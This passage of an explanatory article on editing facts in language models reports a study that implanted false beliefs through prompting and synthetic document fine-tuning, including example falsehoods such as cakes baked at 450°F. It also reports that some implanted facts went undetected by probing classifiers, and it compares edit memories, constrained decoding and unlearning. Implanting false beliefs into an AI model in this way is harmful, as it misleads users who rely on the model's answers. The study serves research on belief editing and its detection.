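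- For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking for the temperature, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and SDF both got the model to use the false facts in such tasks, but failed for many of the obvious falsehoods. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and generating more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help.

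The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while SDF models usually kept it unless it was obviously false. The researchers told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning also made little difference to SDF models.

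Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting leaves the underlying belief unchanged. However, the challenge tests are not quite even-handed, because a prompted model has received one instruction to accept the fact and another to doubt it, and may just be following the second. The internal evidence is also mixed, since a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones labeled most prompted facts true, as it did most SDF facts.

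They therefore ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, training classifiers specifically to recognise implanted falsehoods. These classifiers detected most of them, but missed all the SDF facts about plausible events set after the model's training and three of the five set before it.

The plausibility of an edit therefore affects how to interpret results on the multi-hop benchmarks. A real update, such as a new prime minister, resembles the plausible events that SDF implanted most successfully, while an edit that moves Bucharest to North America is closer to the obvious falsehoods that are hardest to implant. A method that struggles with edits like the Bucharest one may do better with real updates.

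SDF uses about 20 million tokens of documents for each fact, which cost roughly $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, whereas an edit memory needs one sentence. SDF can also make a model mention the new fact in answers where it doesn't belong, which is a failure of locality. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a special marker.

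Training a model on a fact does not guarantee that it can combine that fact with others, either. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one was real.

Slocum and colleagues did not test constrained decoding, but their results suggest that it would affect fewer tasks than a fact in the prompt, which the model reads each time. A constraint affects only the text it covers. For example, an edit might change Orwell's place of death from London to Bucharest. If someone then asks how far his grave in Oxfordshire is from the city where he died, the answer should change from less than 100 kilometres to more than 2,000. A rule that bans the word "London" would not produce this change, because the model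 can give the original distance without naming the city. The rule would also prevent a biography from saying that Orwell lived in London.

### The old fact stays in the weights

A frozen model necessarily keeps the old fact, because the edit doesn't change its weights. The old answer can return whenever the search misses the edit, a long conversation pushes the edit out of the prompt, or another application calls the model directly. Contrastive decoding even needs the old answer as a point of comparison.

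Keeping the old fact in the model has practical advantages. If an edit is wrong, the editor can delete its entry from the edit memory, and the earlier behaviour returns. Undoing a change to the weights requires a saved copy of the original model or a second edit, which may have side effects of its own. Two customers can also share one model and use different edit memories.

Auditing is easier as well, because the memory lists every edit in readable form. The program can log which facts it retrieved, inserted or rejected for each answer. This helps an editor find out whether a failure began in the search or later. But the log covers only the program's actions, so an editor still has to run the substitution test to find out whether a retrieved fact influenced the answer.

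Frozen-model editing cannot prove that information is gone. Suppose someone asks a company to delete their home address from a model, and the company bans the tokens that spell it. The ban stops the model from writing the address in that form, but the model may still translate it, describe the house by its surroundings, or use the address in hidden reasoning to answer another question. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without the ban.

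Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from trained models, uses a stricter standard. Ideally, the model should behave as if it had never learned the information, even when testers rephrase their questions, pressure the model or train it further. A frozen model that learned the address cannot meet that standard. Changing the weights may also fail, because an edit may suppress an answer without removing the information. A company that has to demonstrate removal must therefore test the model with the edit memory and every output constraint switched off.
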